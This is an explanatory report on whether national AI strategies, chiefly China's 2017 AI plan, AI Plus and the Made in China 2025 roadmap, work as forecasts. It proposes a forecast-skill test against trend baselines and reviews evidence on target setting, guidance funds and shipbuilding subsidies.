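# Do National AI Strategies Predict AI Capability and Deployment?

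## What national AI plans contain and how to test them as forecasts

A national artificial intelligence (AI) strategy, also called a plan, is a published government document that sets a country's priorities or targets for AI. Most are a form of industrial policy, meaning government action to expand chosen industries, though many also cover ethics, regulation and schooling. Some include targets, which are results to be reached by a stated date, such as an industry of a given size by 2030.

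Analysts and foreign officials often treat these targets, especially China's, as forecasts. Several of the target dates have passed, so anyone can check how well the targets predicted results.

Canada published the first national AI strategy in March 2017. It was meant to strengthen the country's lead in AI research and enlarge its pool of experts, according to the Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan that July, and Finland's economy ministry followed in December (Digital Watch, *Finland's Age of Artificial Intelligence*). Dutton's *Building an AI World* (2018) counted 18 countries that had followed Canada by the end of 2018, and AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* put the number at more than 30 countries and regions by December 2020.

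Recent counts of national AI strategies differ. The World Bank's *Devising a Strategic Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (Bjurman Bergman and Appaya, 2025) counts more than 75 published strategies, while the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) counts over 60 countries with one. Part of the gap may come from counting documents in one case and countries in the other. The much larger figure of 1,000-plus comes from the OECD's database, *National AI policies & strategies* (2021), which covers policy initiatives of every kind from 69 countries and territories and the EU. Emerging economies accounted for more than half of the strategies newly adopted in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

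### China's order of documents

Chinese plans come in layers, and a target means something different depending on the layer where it sits.

China's top-level plan is its five-year plan, which covers the whole economy. The current one, the fifteenth, runs from 2026 to 2030. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the 2021 plan.

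State Council documents on a single technology or programme rank below it. Examples are the 2017 AI plan and the August 2025 directive on AI Plus, the programme to spread AI through the economy and public services. ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan* explains that the State Council coordinates 26 ministries and 31 province-level governments, so its documents bind the whole administration in a way that a ministry's do not. Ministries then write action plans for their own fields, usually covering a shorter period. For instance, the industry ministry issued a three-year action plan in December 2017, five months after the State Council's AI plan, according to Matt Sheehan's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018).

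Provinces and cities write the last layer of China's AI plans. According to ChinaTalk, ambitious local officials study the State Council's wording for clues to what Beijing will reward and draft their own programmes to match.

This order is by rank, and often differs from the order in which the documents appear. Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* reports that officials first announced AI Plus in the 2024 Government Work Report, the premier's annual address to the legislature, and only later gave a full account of it. The State Council directive came in August 2025, and the five-year plan included the programme in March 2026. A slogan can therefore start in a speech, then enter the five-year plan and city plans at the same time. Anyone testing a target has to find where it first appeared and date the forecast from then. Thirty provincial plans that repeat one national number count as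 a single forecast.

### Four kinds of statement

The statements in a single plan usually vary widely in how much they commit the government to and in whether anyone could later show them to be wrong.

A *priority* names something the government wants more of, with no amount and no date. Most strategies consist largely of priorities. World Bank staff analysed the mission and vision statements of 30 strategies and found that responsible AI, skills and national competitiveness were among the recurring themes. Priorities are an uncertain guide even to a country's current position in AI. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compared 117 policy documents with a map of the AI supply chain that has 14 layers and 137 elements. Governments tended to name familiar end products, such as large language models, and to leave out the materials, packaging and networking hardware that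 make those products work. In some countries, the supply chain positions the government named differed from those the country held.

A *resource commitment* assigns money, computing capacity or staff. Canada's strategy began with C$125 million over five years for research and talent, according to HolonIQ's *The Global AI Strategy Landscape*. In the Government AI Readiness Index, published by the consultancy Oxford Insights, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) found that long-term direction is increasingly common but many countries still lack dedicated AI funding. According to the World Economic Forum article, only "a handful" of governments have backed their strategies with dedicated national computing investment. The OECD's entry on China's 2017 plan, *National New Generation AI Plan*, lists a US$2.1 billion technology park in Beijing but marks budget information as unavailable.

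A *numerical target* is a number to be reached by a set date. The 2017 plan called for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030 and related industries worth 10 trillion. The AI Plus directive set adoption targets of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Such targets are not always testable. ChinaTalk considers the AI Plus goals "more symbolic than rigorous" because the directive came without an objective measure of adoption.

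Few national AI strategies outside China contain numbers, even untestable ones. *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Pelissari, Suyama and colleagues, 2025) describes most strategies as aspirational. It lists only Finland, France and Hungary among EU members as having set performance indicators, and only a few countries elsewhere, such as Canada and South Korea. It then tries to fit indicators to Brazil's existing strategy, narrowing 56 candidates to 30 judged feasible. An indicator only specifies what to measure, and it becomes a target when the government adds a value and a date.

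A *claim about rank* places the country relative to others. The 2017 plan makes three such claims: level with competitors by 2020, world-leading in some AI fields by 2025, and the primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Finland's government set out to make the country a leader in applying AI. Such claims depend on what rivals do, so a country can meet all its domestic goals and still fall short.

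They also depend on who draws up the ranking. China rose from 23rd in Oxford Insights' 2024 readiness index to 8th in the 2025 edition. Some of the jump may come from a change in what the index measures, from how ready a government was to use AI in public services to how far it could harness AI for the public. Iida and colleagues think 8th is too low, since outsiders can see little of how China deploys AI.

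### What a plan might predict

A national AI plan might predict spending, the size of an industry, technical capability or use, so there are at least four ways to test whether it came true. The results can differ because one of these can grow without the others. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China writes in the DigiChina forum that local governments raced to build data centres to hit official targets, often with little regard for demand. The plans would have looked accurate in a test of construction, but perhaps not in a test of how much the finished data centres were used.

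Industry size is the revenue of firms classed as AI firms, so a broader definition gives a larger industry. Technical capability is even harder to assign to a country. Liu and Turobov link companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but find only one on Swiss soil. Vietnam has one position through its own firms and four on its territory. A forecast about "Swiss capability" could therefore be right or wrong depending on which count it uses. Measures of AI use don't show whether that use is beneficial. Analysts at MERICS, a German research institute on China, question how to judge whether AI Plus has worked, and suggest that productivity per worker would be a more informative measure than adoption.

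The kind of statement and the kind of outcome pair up roughly as follows.

| Statement | Outcome it bears on most directly | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | Spending | Money does not move towards the named field |
| Resource commitment | Spending | The government pays out less, or later, than it announced |
| Numerical target | Industry size or use | The measured figure on the date is far from the target |
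| Claim about rank | Technical capability | Rivals are still ahead on a measure that the tester fixed beforehand |

Counting strategies tests none of this. Stanford HAI's researchers caution that their own map of national strategies shows "policy intent rather than actual progress".

### Three tests

The simplest test is whether the country met its target. This test favours timid planners, because a government that sets its targets low enough will meet them all.

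The ratio of outcome to target is more informative. A ratio of 1 means that the country met its target exactly, 0.5 means that it got halfway, and 2 means that it doubled the target. The ratio shows how far off the planners were, but not whether extending past growth in a straight line would have given a more accurate forecast.

For that, a tester needs a trend baseline, the result to expect if growth before the plan had simply continued. *Forecast skill* compares the two errors:

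skill = 1 − |outcome − target| / |outcome − trend baseline|

The upright bars mean the size of the gap, whatever its direction. A skill of 1 is a perfect forecast, 0 means the target was as far from the outcome as the trend was, and a negative number means the trend was closer. Weather forecasters score their forecasts similarly, against a reference such as the seasonal average.

In an invented example, a government sets a target of 400 billion yuan for an industry. Past growth, if continued, would give 500 billion, and the outcome is 1,000 billion. The industry reaches 2.5 times its target, but the target is a worse forecast than the trend. The target misses the outcome by 600 billion and the trend misses it by 500 billion, so the target's skill is 1 − 600/500, or −0.2.

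If the target is instead 1,200 billion and everything else stays the same, the country misses it, with a ratio of 0.83, but skill is 1 − 200/500, or 0.6. Unlike the earlier target, this one was useful as a forecast, even though the country missed it.

Chinese solar power is an example of the first pattern. Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University, writing in the DigiChina forum, describes China's clean-energy plans as "under promise, over deliver". The country added 55 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2021 and 315 gigawatts in 2025. The total for 2021 to 2025 was about 950 gigawatts, which in Wallace's view dramatically exceeded the five-year plan for the period. That was a policy success, but it made the plan a poor forecast, and anyone who used the plan to estimate the size of the solar market would have badly underestimated it.

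The main weakness of the skill score is that it depends on the choice of baseline. In another invented example, an industry grew from 100 to 200 in the five years before a plan. Adding the same amount over the next five years gives a baseline of 300, while growing at the same rate gives 400. With a target of 350 and an outcome of 390, skill is 0.56 against the first baseline and −3 against the second. Both baselines are reasonable, so the tester has to choose one before looking at the outcome or report both. The tester should also distrust any score where the baseline is very close to the outcome, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

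### When the plan causes the result

Unlike a weather forecast, publishing a plan can bring about what it announces. MacroPolo's *The Plan* describes how this happened with the 2017 AI plan. Mayors, university presidents and provincial transport chiefs learned from the 2030 goal that they would be rewarded for promoting AI, so they bought AI products and subsidised AI companies. Those purchases are revenue for AI firms, so the industry could reach its target size even if the planners foresaw nothing about the technology. Similarly, a company that announces 100 new jobs and then hires 100 people has not predicted the labour market.

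*Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) treats objectives, foresight methods and implementation instruments as separate parts of a policy. The separation is useful because an objective can come with strong instruments and no foresight.

Whether it matters that a target is self-fulfilling depends on the question. An investor who only wants to know how large the industry will be can use such a target, and it rightly counts toward the skill score. Testing whether Chinese planners understand where AI is heading requires a comparison as well as the score, for example between fields that the plan named and similar fields that it left out.

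Outside events can also make a plan outdated. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society points out in the DigiChina forum that officials drafted the 2021 five-year plan before the United States imposed its sweeping controls on chip exports and before generative AI became the main field of competition.

### Blueprint or signal

Since 2017, there have been two competing readings of China's plans. One treats them as blueprints, with dates that show when things will happen. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, gave the best-known version of this reading at a conference in November 2017. According to Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017), Schmidt accepted the plan's timeline and expected China to catch up with the United States by 2020, be "better than us" by 2025, and dominate by 2030.

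The three dates come from the plan, but the claims attached to them became stronger in the retelling. The State Council's goal for 2025 was to lead the world in *some* fields of AI, which is much less ambitious than being better than the United States. The retelling also turned the plan's goals into predictions.

Sheehan set out the rival view a few months later in the essay published by MacroPolo (2018), calling the plan a "wish list". Sheehan argued that AI has too many possible uses for central planning to work well, so Beijing has to rely on private companies while local officials encourage whatever AI activity they can. Sheehan still found the plan far more detailed than recent five-year plans, noting that in places it even set percentage accuracies for AI systems.

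Others have since read newer documents the same way. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes AI Plus, up to the August 2025 directive, as mostly a "rallying signal" to mobilise resources across the Chinese system, and Triolo thinks five-year plans long ago became high-level guidance. Sheehan's *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* gives both bearish and bullish cases for AI Plus.

If the plans are blueprints, outcomes should land near the targets and dates, and the targets should predict them better than extending the existing trend would. If the plans are signals, most of their information is about direction, so money and local programmes should move towards the named fields while results scatter widely around the stated numbers. Targets that officials can reach by spending, such as a count of data centres or the revenue of subsidised firms, don't help distinguish between the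 two readings, because both allow for success there. Technical targets and claims about world rank are better evidence because officials can't reach them by spending alone.

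## How planners set their targets

Chinese planners usually start from a market forecast and then adjust it to suit a political goal. The clearest example is the technical roadmap for Made in China 2025, because the people who wrote it also described how they did so. Made in China 2025 is the ten-year manufacturing plan that the State Council issued in May 2015. Less is known about the numbers in the 2017 AI plan, but more is known about the rivalry between the ministries behind it.

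### The Green Book

The government chose the industries before the experts set any targets. By late April 2015, four ministries had sent the State Council a draft of Made in China 2025 that named ten priority sectors, according to Beijing Review's *'Made in China 2025' to Outline Future Roadmap for Manufacturing* (2015). Work on the roadmap had started only in mid-April, so the experts' job was to decide what each sector should achieve.

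The foreword to the National Manufacturing Strategy Advisory Committee's *《中国制造 2025》重点领域技术路线图* (2015), the original Chinese text of the roadmap usually called the Green Book, describes how it was drafted. The organisers brought in 48 members of China's national academies and more than 400 other experts and company executives. The car group alone had 89 people, from the manufacturers' association, leading firms, universities and research institutes. The groups went through six drafts before the committee adopted the text on 25 August, about four months after they began.

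Company executives know what their factories can do, but they also have a stake in the targets. A high target may attract public money, while a low one is easier to meet, so it isn't clear whether their interests pushed the targets up or down.

Chapters typically open with a demand forecast and then set objectives. For mobile network equipment, the drafters used forecasts from sources such as the International Telecommunication Union and the research firm Gartner, which put the world market at US$52 billion in 2020 and US$64 billion in 2025. They then set targets for Chinese-made equipment of 35% of that market in 2020 and 40% in 2025, which imply sales of about US$18 billion and US$26 billion. The sales figures can therefore be wrong because of the market forecast, the Chinese share, or both.

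A test of the plan's target for industrial robots could give different results depending on whether it uses units sold or market share. The drafters expected annual sales in China to rise from 56,000 robots in 2014 to 260,000 in 2025, with Chinese brands taking at least 70%, or 182,000 robots. If the market grew to twice the forecast size, Chinese brands could sell 182,000 robots with a share of only 35%. They would match the number of robots implied by the plan but reach only half its stated target share.

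The Green Book has more than 250 targets, and they vary in how closely they follow existing trends. *Made in China 2025* (Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian, 2025), a staff paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, found that targets in industries where China was already strong, such as shipbuilding and high-speed rail, largely matched the direction of growth. These targets are easy to hit, but they predict outcomes hardly any better than extending the existing trend would.

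Other targets probably came from political goals. Made in China 2025 called for 70% self-sufficiency in core components and key materials by 2025, and Blaugher and colleagues think the drafters likely raised some of the Green Book's numbers to match. The robotics chapter is consistent with that, with 70% targets for both Chinese robot brands and Chinese-made key components. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody outside the process has published the earlier drafts. Targets set this way tend to be too high, and the chip projections were far too high.

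The committee presented the Green Book as advice for companies, lenders and government departments. Most observers see it as a political document with high-level backing, according to Rhodium Group's *Was MIC25 Successful* (2025), although China's industry ministry calls it purely scientific. Good evidence supports the observers' view. A vice premier led the committee, according to CSET's *Roadmap of Major Technical Domains for Made in China 2025* (2020), an English translation of the first chapter. Rhodium Group also found that major banks cite the roadmap in their reports as guidance for lending. Companies did not have to meet the targets, but those in a named field could expect easier credit. The drafters had little reason to be cautious, because nobody was formally responsible if a target was missed.

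### Revised targets

The committee planned from the start to revise the roadmap every two years. New editions followed in 2017, 2019 and 2023, according to Blaugher and colleagues, with changed targets for the original ten sectors and goals for additional ones, such as construction machinery. (Rhodium Group dates the first update to 2018, perhaps because that edition came out after the year in its title.)

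Regular revision makes sense for a guide for companies, since technology changes quickly. But it makes the targets harder to score as forecasts, because a target set in 2023 for 2025 covers only two years.

In an invented example, planners in 2015 want Chinese firms to hold 70% of some market by 2025. By 2023 the share is 46% and rising by 3 percentage points a year, so they cut the target to 50%. The share in 2025 is 53%, which beats the revised target but misses the original by 17 points. Even the revised target is a poor forecast. It is off by 3 points, while extending the trend from 2023 gives 52%, which is off by 1. The revised target's skill relative to the trend is therefore 1 − 3/1, or −2. A fair test uses the targets in a plan's first edition, as Blaugher and colleagues did.

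A target can also become easier while its number stays the same. Rhodium Group found that the Green Book uses several measures of self-sufficiency. One counts everything made in China, another counts only goods that Chinese firms design and produce, and another counts only parts that are both made locally and under Chinese control. An executive told Rhodium that companies had been "quietly told" any production in China could count, which would include foreign-owned factories. Interviews suggested that this leniency often ended once local rivals were strong enough to compete.

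### Who wrote the 2017 AI plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Two professors who advised on China's AI plan called it a "Sputnik moment", according to *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018). The Chinese Academy of Engineering proposed a programme called "AI 2.0", and in February 2017 the government added it to a list of 15 science megaprojects, a status that brings substantial funding. The State Council published the AI plan that July.

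The science ministry led the work and had much to gain from it. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, describe it as a relatively small ministry that oversees few companies but controls most of the central government's research money. The plan placed the office responsible for carrying it out inside the ministry. In 2016, the science ministry had shared an earlier AI plan with the industry ministry, the internet regulator and the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful economic planning agency. Ding points out that the 2017 plan mentioned none of those three.

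By November 2017, 15 other agencies had joined the new office. The industry ministry also convened 30 leading companies to develop the indicators for its three-year action plan, so some companies helped choose the indicators that would be used to measure their own progress.

*China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, August 2017) contains three readings of the State Council's plan by the analysts who translated it. Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre saw a legacy of central planning, in which officials identify one basic problem, here that productivity lags behind people's material needs, and derive layers of smaller problems from it. Like Sheehan, Creemers saw the result as a wish list. He thought it gave little explanation of how to achieve its goals and included some passages only to placate rival agencies. He called the plan "not a moonshot" because it lacked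 a single clear goal, but he still expected the government to spend heavily on it.

Paul Triolo and Graham Webster saw China's AI plan as a bureaucratic manoeuvre by a "waning" science ministry that wanted to stay relevant. They still expected China to be among the leaders in several uses of AI by 2030, because private companies already had momentum. Elsa Kania put more weight on the plan, with its detailed research agenda and significant funding, and thought China could surpass the United States.

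These readings are partly compatible, since a ministry can write a plan out of self-interest and then fund it well. They differ mainly over how much the plan adds to what companies would have done without it. If Triolo and Webster are right, meeting the 2030 goal may be little evidence of the planners' foresight. The absence of the missing agencies supports their account of who wrote the plan and why. The word "waning" is harder to reconcile with the ministry's control of most central research funding.

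None of these readings explains where the plan's numbers came from. Ding compared the plan's 2020 target for the core AI industry, 150 billion yuan, with the research firm iiMedia's estimate of 15 billion yuan for 2017. Reaching the target from that estimate would take growth of about 115% a year, but the later targets of 400 billion yuan for 2025 and 1 trillion for 2030 require only about 20% a year. Such an abrupt slowdown would be strange in a forecast. More likely, the drafters counted many more firms than iiMedia did. Ding also warns that the State Council may have used a different estimate.

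Market forecasts could not have helped the drafters much. In 2017, the McKinsey Global Institute cited forecasts for the world AI market in 2025 that ranged from US$644 million to US$126 billion, an almost 200-fold difference. China's 2025 target, about US$60 billion, was nearly half of the highest forecast for the whole world. The plan's translators later suggested in DigiChina's retrospective *AI Policy and China* that its drafters might admit that their targets for specific years were "educated guesses".

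### How targets rise from centre to city

Provinces and cities often set targets above the national one in their own plans. The best evidence comes from economic growth targets. *Target Setting in Tournaments* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) collects these from national and provincial plans going back to 1986 and from city plans for 2004 to 2015. The targets are no longer binding, but officials at every level still set them.

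| Year | Central target | Average provincial target | Average city target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 8.0% | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| 2011 | 8.0% | 11.0% | 13.7% |
| 2015 | 7.0% | 8.3% | 8.7% |

In the three five-year plans from 2001 to 2015, every province set a higher growth target than the central government did. The gap shrank after Xi Jinping played down GDP growth in 2014. In the plan for 2016 to 2020, the average provincial target was 7.7%, compared with a central target of about 6.5%, and a tenth of provinces set targets below the central one.

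Li and colleagues attribute the increase to competition for promotion. In their model, officials take a higher target to mean that growth will count for more, so they work harder, but they give up if the target is too high. Officials with fewer rivals have better odds of promotion and will tolerate a higher target. There are 31 provincial units but only 10 or 11 cities in an average province, so the model predicts higher targets at lower levels of government.

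If this is right, provinces with more cities should set lower targets. They did when the researchers counted only the larger cities that together make up 70% of a province's economy. Each additional city in that count was associated with a five-year target 0.13 percentage points lower. Counting all cities gave a much weaker result, which became statistically significant only when the researchers used the number of cities in 1956 to guard against reverse causation. They also tested whether local governments set high targets to get more money from higher levels of government, and found no link between targets and transfer payments.

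The raised targets do help predict reported growth. When a province set its annual target one percentage point higher, it reported about 0.5 points more growth, after controlling for the year, the province and its previous growth. The figure for cities was about the same. The targets may not have caused the growth, since officials may aim higher when they expect a good year. As forecasts, the levels of the targets are less reliable than the differences between them. City targets for 2011 averaged 13.7%, while the central government's target was 8%.

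This research does not cover AI targets, which are harder to compare because cities define the industry differently. But local officials have similar reasons to set AI targets above the national one, so a province's higher target is weak evidence that its AI industry will grow faster.

The worst case in China's history came from targets that the central government set directly for localities. From 1958, it gave most counties a grain yield target based on their location, and all of these targets seem to have been unrealistically high. *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine* (Liu and Zhou, 2019) compares counties near the boundaries between target zones and finds that higher targets led officials to take too much grain. A target one standard deviation higher raised the death rate in 1960 by 18 per 1,000 people.

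### Reading the wording and the issuer

A target's issuer gives a first idea of how it was set. State Council targets tend to be round numbers many years away, and they reflect what leaders want as much as what they expect. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) noted that the industry ministry's AI plan for 2018 to 2020, by contrast, had concrete metrics that observers could use to measure progress. Ministries that consult companies and plan only three years ahead should set targets closer to the trend, which makes them more accurate but less informative about sudden change.

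The choice of verb also affects how firm a target is. In the Chinese text of the Green Book, the market shares for telecoms equipment come with the word *yuji*, "expected", which marks them as projections. The robot market shares have no such word, and Chinese brands are to reach 70%. For research and manufacturing capability in robotics, the drafters used a phrase closer to "strive to reach", which is a weaker commitment. Translation can hide these differences. In CSET's English version, Chinese-made phones "will account for" 75% of the home market by 2020, but the Chinese text gives this share as expected.

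Where a number appears in a document can also help show whether it is a target. The projection that China would meet about half of its own demand for chips by 2020 is in the Green Book's section on demand, not its section on objectives. Many later readers have treated it as a target anyway.

Finally, a target's wording determines what counts toward it. The robotics chapter sets its 70% share target for robots of Chinese *brands*, but requires only that components be Chinese-*made*. A foreign company's factory in China can't help meet the first target but may help meet the second, depending on how officials interpret the rule.

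## Whether money follows the plan, and what it produces

A government can name an industry in a plan without spending any money on it. The plan helps predict what happens next only if officials back the industry with money or orders and that support changes what firms do. Economists have tested both steps, mostly with data on Chinese manufacturers from about 2000 to 2018 and on AI firms up to 2023. Support often makes an industry bigger, but there is little evidence that it makes firms more productive.

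### How support reaches firms

*China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026) describes 18 instruments that China's government uses to steer industry. Five are most relevant to whether money follows a plan.

| Instrument | How it helps a firm | Size and recent trend |
|---|---|---|
| Direct subsidy | Cash grant from central or local government | Listed firms reported 80 billion yuan in 2013, 240 billion in 2022 and 182 billion in 2025 |
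| Tax relief | Lower profits tax for high-tech firms (15% instead of 25%) and a double deduction for research spending | Worth about 367 billion yuan to listed firms in 2022 and 308 billion in 2025 |
| Credit | Loans below the market rate, mostly from state banks | Worth more than 2% of firms' revenue in 2023, on an OECD estimate |
| Procurement | Public bodies buy the firm's products | 4.1% of GDP in 2016, 2.5% in 2024 |
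| Guidance fund | A state-backed fund buys a stake in the firm | More than 13 trillion yuan committed by 2025, about half of it invested |

Cash subsidies are the easiest form of support to measure, because companies on China's stock exchanges have to report them. They are fairly small, at about 0.3% of those companies' revenue in 2025. The OECD's estimate for cheap credit covers a different group of firms, but it is so much larger that a study of cash subsidies alone probably misses most of the support.

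China's cash subsidies have fallen since 2022, even though AI features far more in the newest five-year plan than in the previous one. DiPippo and colleagues attribute much of the fall to the property slump, which cut the land sales that local governments relied on for revenue. Beijing now relies more on mandates. These orders to state firms and public bodies cost the treasury little. Rules from September 2025, for example, give goods made in China a 20% price advantage when firms bid for government contracts. The buyers bear the cost, so this support does not appear in subsidy totals. The fall in subsidies therefore does not mean that China's priorities have weakened.

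Money also goes to industries that are not priorities in any technology plan. Between 2021 and 2025, subsidies were largest relative to profits in retail and farming, where profits were thin and officials wanted to protect jobs. Strategic industries came next: software, semiconductors, other electronics and cars. A large subsidy is therefore only weak evidence that an industry is a priority.

### Five-year plans and the industries they favoured

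The broadest test of China's five-year plans covers the Tenth to the Thirteenth (2001, 2006, 2011 and 2016). *How Do U.S. Firms Withstand Foreign Industrial Policies?* (Cen, Fos and Jiang, 2024) uses yearly government surveys of Chinese manufacturers from 1998 to 2013. It compares how favoured industries changed between the five years before and after each plan with how industries the plan had not encouraged changed. After a plan, the number of firms grew 14.5% more in the favoured industries, and employment grew 12.5% more.

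The survey data end before the 2016 plan, so these figures come from the three earlier plans. The surveys also leave out firms below a minimum revenue, so some of the "new" firms may be existing firms that grew past the threshold.

The study can't show that money follows a plan, because the researchers counted an industry as favoured only if a plan encouraged it and its subsidies then grew faster than the median industry's. Encouraged industries with slower subsidy growth are in neither the favoured group nor the comparison group.

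The estimate of 14.5% is probably too high for an industry about which a forecaster knows only that the plan named it. In a hypothetical example, a plan names ten industries. Subsidies then grow quickly in five of them, and those five expand by 20% more than industries outside the plan. The other five get little money and expand no faster than industries outside the plan. The researchers' method would give an effect of 20%. But nobody can know when the plan is published which five will get the money, so a reader should expect an average effect of only 10%.

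Compared with plants in other industries, the average American plant in the favoured industries cut employment by about 5% and output by about 3.6%, and its chance of closing rose by one percentage point from the usual 8%.

US investors don't seem to have expected this. Before a plan, the share prices of US firms in the favoured industries moved in line with those of other US firms. They fell in the year of the plan and again in the year after. US firms in these industries also cut their job advertisements only once the plan was in force. In China, share prices in the favoured industries began to rise about a month before the announcement, which suggests that the plan leaked or that investors guessed it was coming.

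So investors learned something new from the list of favoured industries, which supports reading plans as forecasts. It is less clear exactly what they were reacting to, because Cen and colleagues measured American share prices at the end of each year. By then, investors could have reacted to the plan, the first subsidies or something else that happened that year.

### Guidance funds and AI

For AI, the best evidence on spending concerns China's government guidance funds. Governments supply part of the capital and set the priorities, and professional managers usually choose the firms. The best known is the national chip fund, set up in 2014. According to DiPippo and colleagues, China had fewer than 100 guidance funds in 2014 and more than 2,100 by 2024.

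Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, compiled data on 1,863 Chinese government venture capital funds. About 73% of the money passes through other investment funds, some of which invest in further funds, so the researchers traced it through four layers until they could link more than 90% of the investments to specific firms. They estimate that the funds invested US$912 billion in the decade to mid-2023. Each year's investment was comparable to what the United States spent on all its industrial policies.

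Government funds put 23% of their money, roughly US$210 billion, into AI firms. AI was a named priority, yet private venture capital funds put in almost as large a share, 21%. The two groups also shared four of their top five sectors. Perhaps private investors copied the state's priorities, or perhaps both groups were after the same promising technology, in which case investors learned little from the plans. Either way, one could have predicted the government share almost exactly from the private share alone.

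The timing doesn't suggest that the 2017 AI plan caused the boom in funds either. Provinces and cities set up an average of 238 funds a year from 2013 to 2018, and only 115 a year from 2019. The boom began four years before the AI plan and ended less than two years after it. These counts cover funds for all industries, so a shift towards AI could have happened without showing in them.

The 23% figure depends on a broad definition of AI. The researchers identified 1.4 million AI firms from official registration records, and a company that describes itself in AI terms in those records may do little AI work.

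Private funds cluster in the rich coastal provinces, while government funds cover the country more evenly. Poorer provinces have more government funds than expected from their share of AI firms. Many local funds have to invest at home, so their location is a better indication of which government paid than of where AI firms were most promising.

Within AI, government funds tended to choose weaker firms than private funds did. Beraja and colleagues measured a firm's strength by how many AI software products it had made before the investment. After the investment, firms with government money increased their software output faster than firms with private money. According to Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary of the research, the output of government-backed firms grew by 500% by 2023, though privately backed firms still produced more in total.

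Part of that difference may be arithmetic. In an invented example, a firm that goes from 2 products to 12 grows by 500%, while one that goes from 10 to 40 grows by 300%, even though it adds 30 products and the first adds 10.

Firms funded by a fund in their own region had produced more software by 2023 than firms funded from elsewhere, although the two groups started at the same level. This was true of both government and private funds, so local knowledge seems to help investors choose firms.

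Of the 9,623 AI firms with government or private funding, 4,115 had both, and 71% of those got the government money first. Beraja and colleagues think private investors treat the government's choice as a sign of which firms officials favour. But government funds may simply invest earlier in a firm's life, which would produce the same order. Private investors were much more likely to follow when a government fund had bought into the firm directly than when its money had arrived through another fund. This supports the researchers' view, because the route shouldn't matter if the cash alone attracted investors.

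The government also buys AI, spending an estimated US$5.6 billion a year according to Beraja and colleagues, roughly a quarter of what the funds invest in AI firms in an average year. They also cite their earlier finding that government purchases of facial recognition systems were important in stimulating innovation.

Announced fund sizes predict spending poorly. DiPippo and colleagues cite Wei, Ang and Jia (2023), who found that only 26% of 1,849 guidance funds had reached their target size by 2021, and that about a third had made any investment. By 2025, about half of the 13 trillion yuan committed had been invested.

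The funds' design also limits what they can achieve. More than half of local funds made start-ups promise to buy back their shares if they missed revenue or listing goals, which makes the investment something like a loan. The typical fund lasts six or seven years, but many advanced technology firms need 12 to 15. In January 2025 the State Council told funds to tolerate normal losses, and in January 2026 ministries added lists of permitted and forbidden investments. It is too early to know whether either change has helped the funds choose better firms.

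Beraja and colleagues write that they would need more evidence to say whether the gains in innovation justify the investment. They also warn that funds give officials wide discretion, which creates opportunities for corruption.

### Shipbuilding: a target met early and at great cost

Chinese shipbuilding shows what can happen when a plan is funded. In 2002, when China had roughly a tenth of the world market, Premier Zhu Rongji said that China hoped to be the largest shipbuilding country by 2015. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2024) report in *Industrial Policy* that the five-year plan for 2006 to 2010 made shipbuilding a strategic industry, with yearly output targets of 15 million deadweight tons (a measure of how much a ship can carry) by 2010 and 22 million by 2015. China met both targets several years early, and its share of world orders rose from 14% in 2003 to 53% in 2009.

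Zhu's goal was a better forecast than the trend. China's share had risen by a little over one percentage point a year between 2000 and 2003, and at that rate it would have reached about 30% in 2015, still below South Korea's 42% in 2003. China took the lead about six years earlier than Zhu had aimed for.

To find out how much of this the government had paid for, the researchers first had to estimate the subsidies, because no public record covers them all. They inferred them from how shipyards behaved. A yard should keep building until one more ship would cost more than it sells for. In a simplified version of their model, the cost of one more ship is c₁ + 2c₂q, where q is the number of ships the yard builds, so costs rise as the yard fills up. At a price P the yard builds

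q = (P − c₁) / 2c₂

ships. A subsidy of s per ship raises this to (P − c₁ + s) / 2c₂. The researchers estimated the cost terms from the years before 2006, when the subsidies began, and then calculated what s must have been to explain later output.

In an invented example, c₁ is 10, c₂ is 1 and ships sell for 30, so an unsubsidised yard builds 10. If it builds 12 at the same price, the last ship costs 34 to make. Without a subsidy the yard would lose 4 on that ship, so the subsidy must be about 4 per ship.

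After 2006, Chinese yards built as if their costs had fallen by 13% to 20%. The researchers' checks suggest that the yards had not simply become more efficient. Japanese and South Korean yards showed no such change, so a general advance in technology can't explain the drop. It also remained when the researchers looked only at yards that existed before 2001, or only at small bulk carriers, a simple kind of ship that China already built in quantity.

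The full model is dynamic, so firms consider the future when they decide whether to open, expand or close a yard. An investor opens a yard if its expected lifetime profits exceed the setup cost. A rush of new yards that expected profits can't explain therefore points to an entry subsidy, such as cheap coastal land or easy licensing. The researchers estimate that setup costs fell by 51% to 64% in 2006, depending on the province.

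They estimate that subsidies from 2006 to 2013 totaled US$91 billion, nearly half of the industry's revenue. Entry subsidies made up 69% of the total, production subsidies 25% and investment subsidies 6%.

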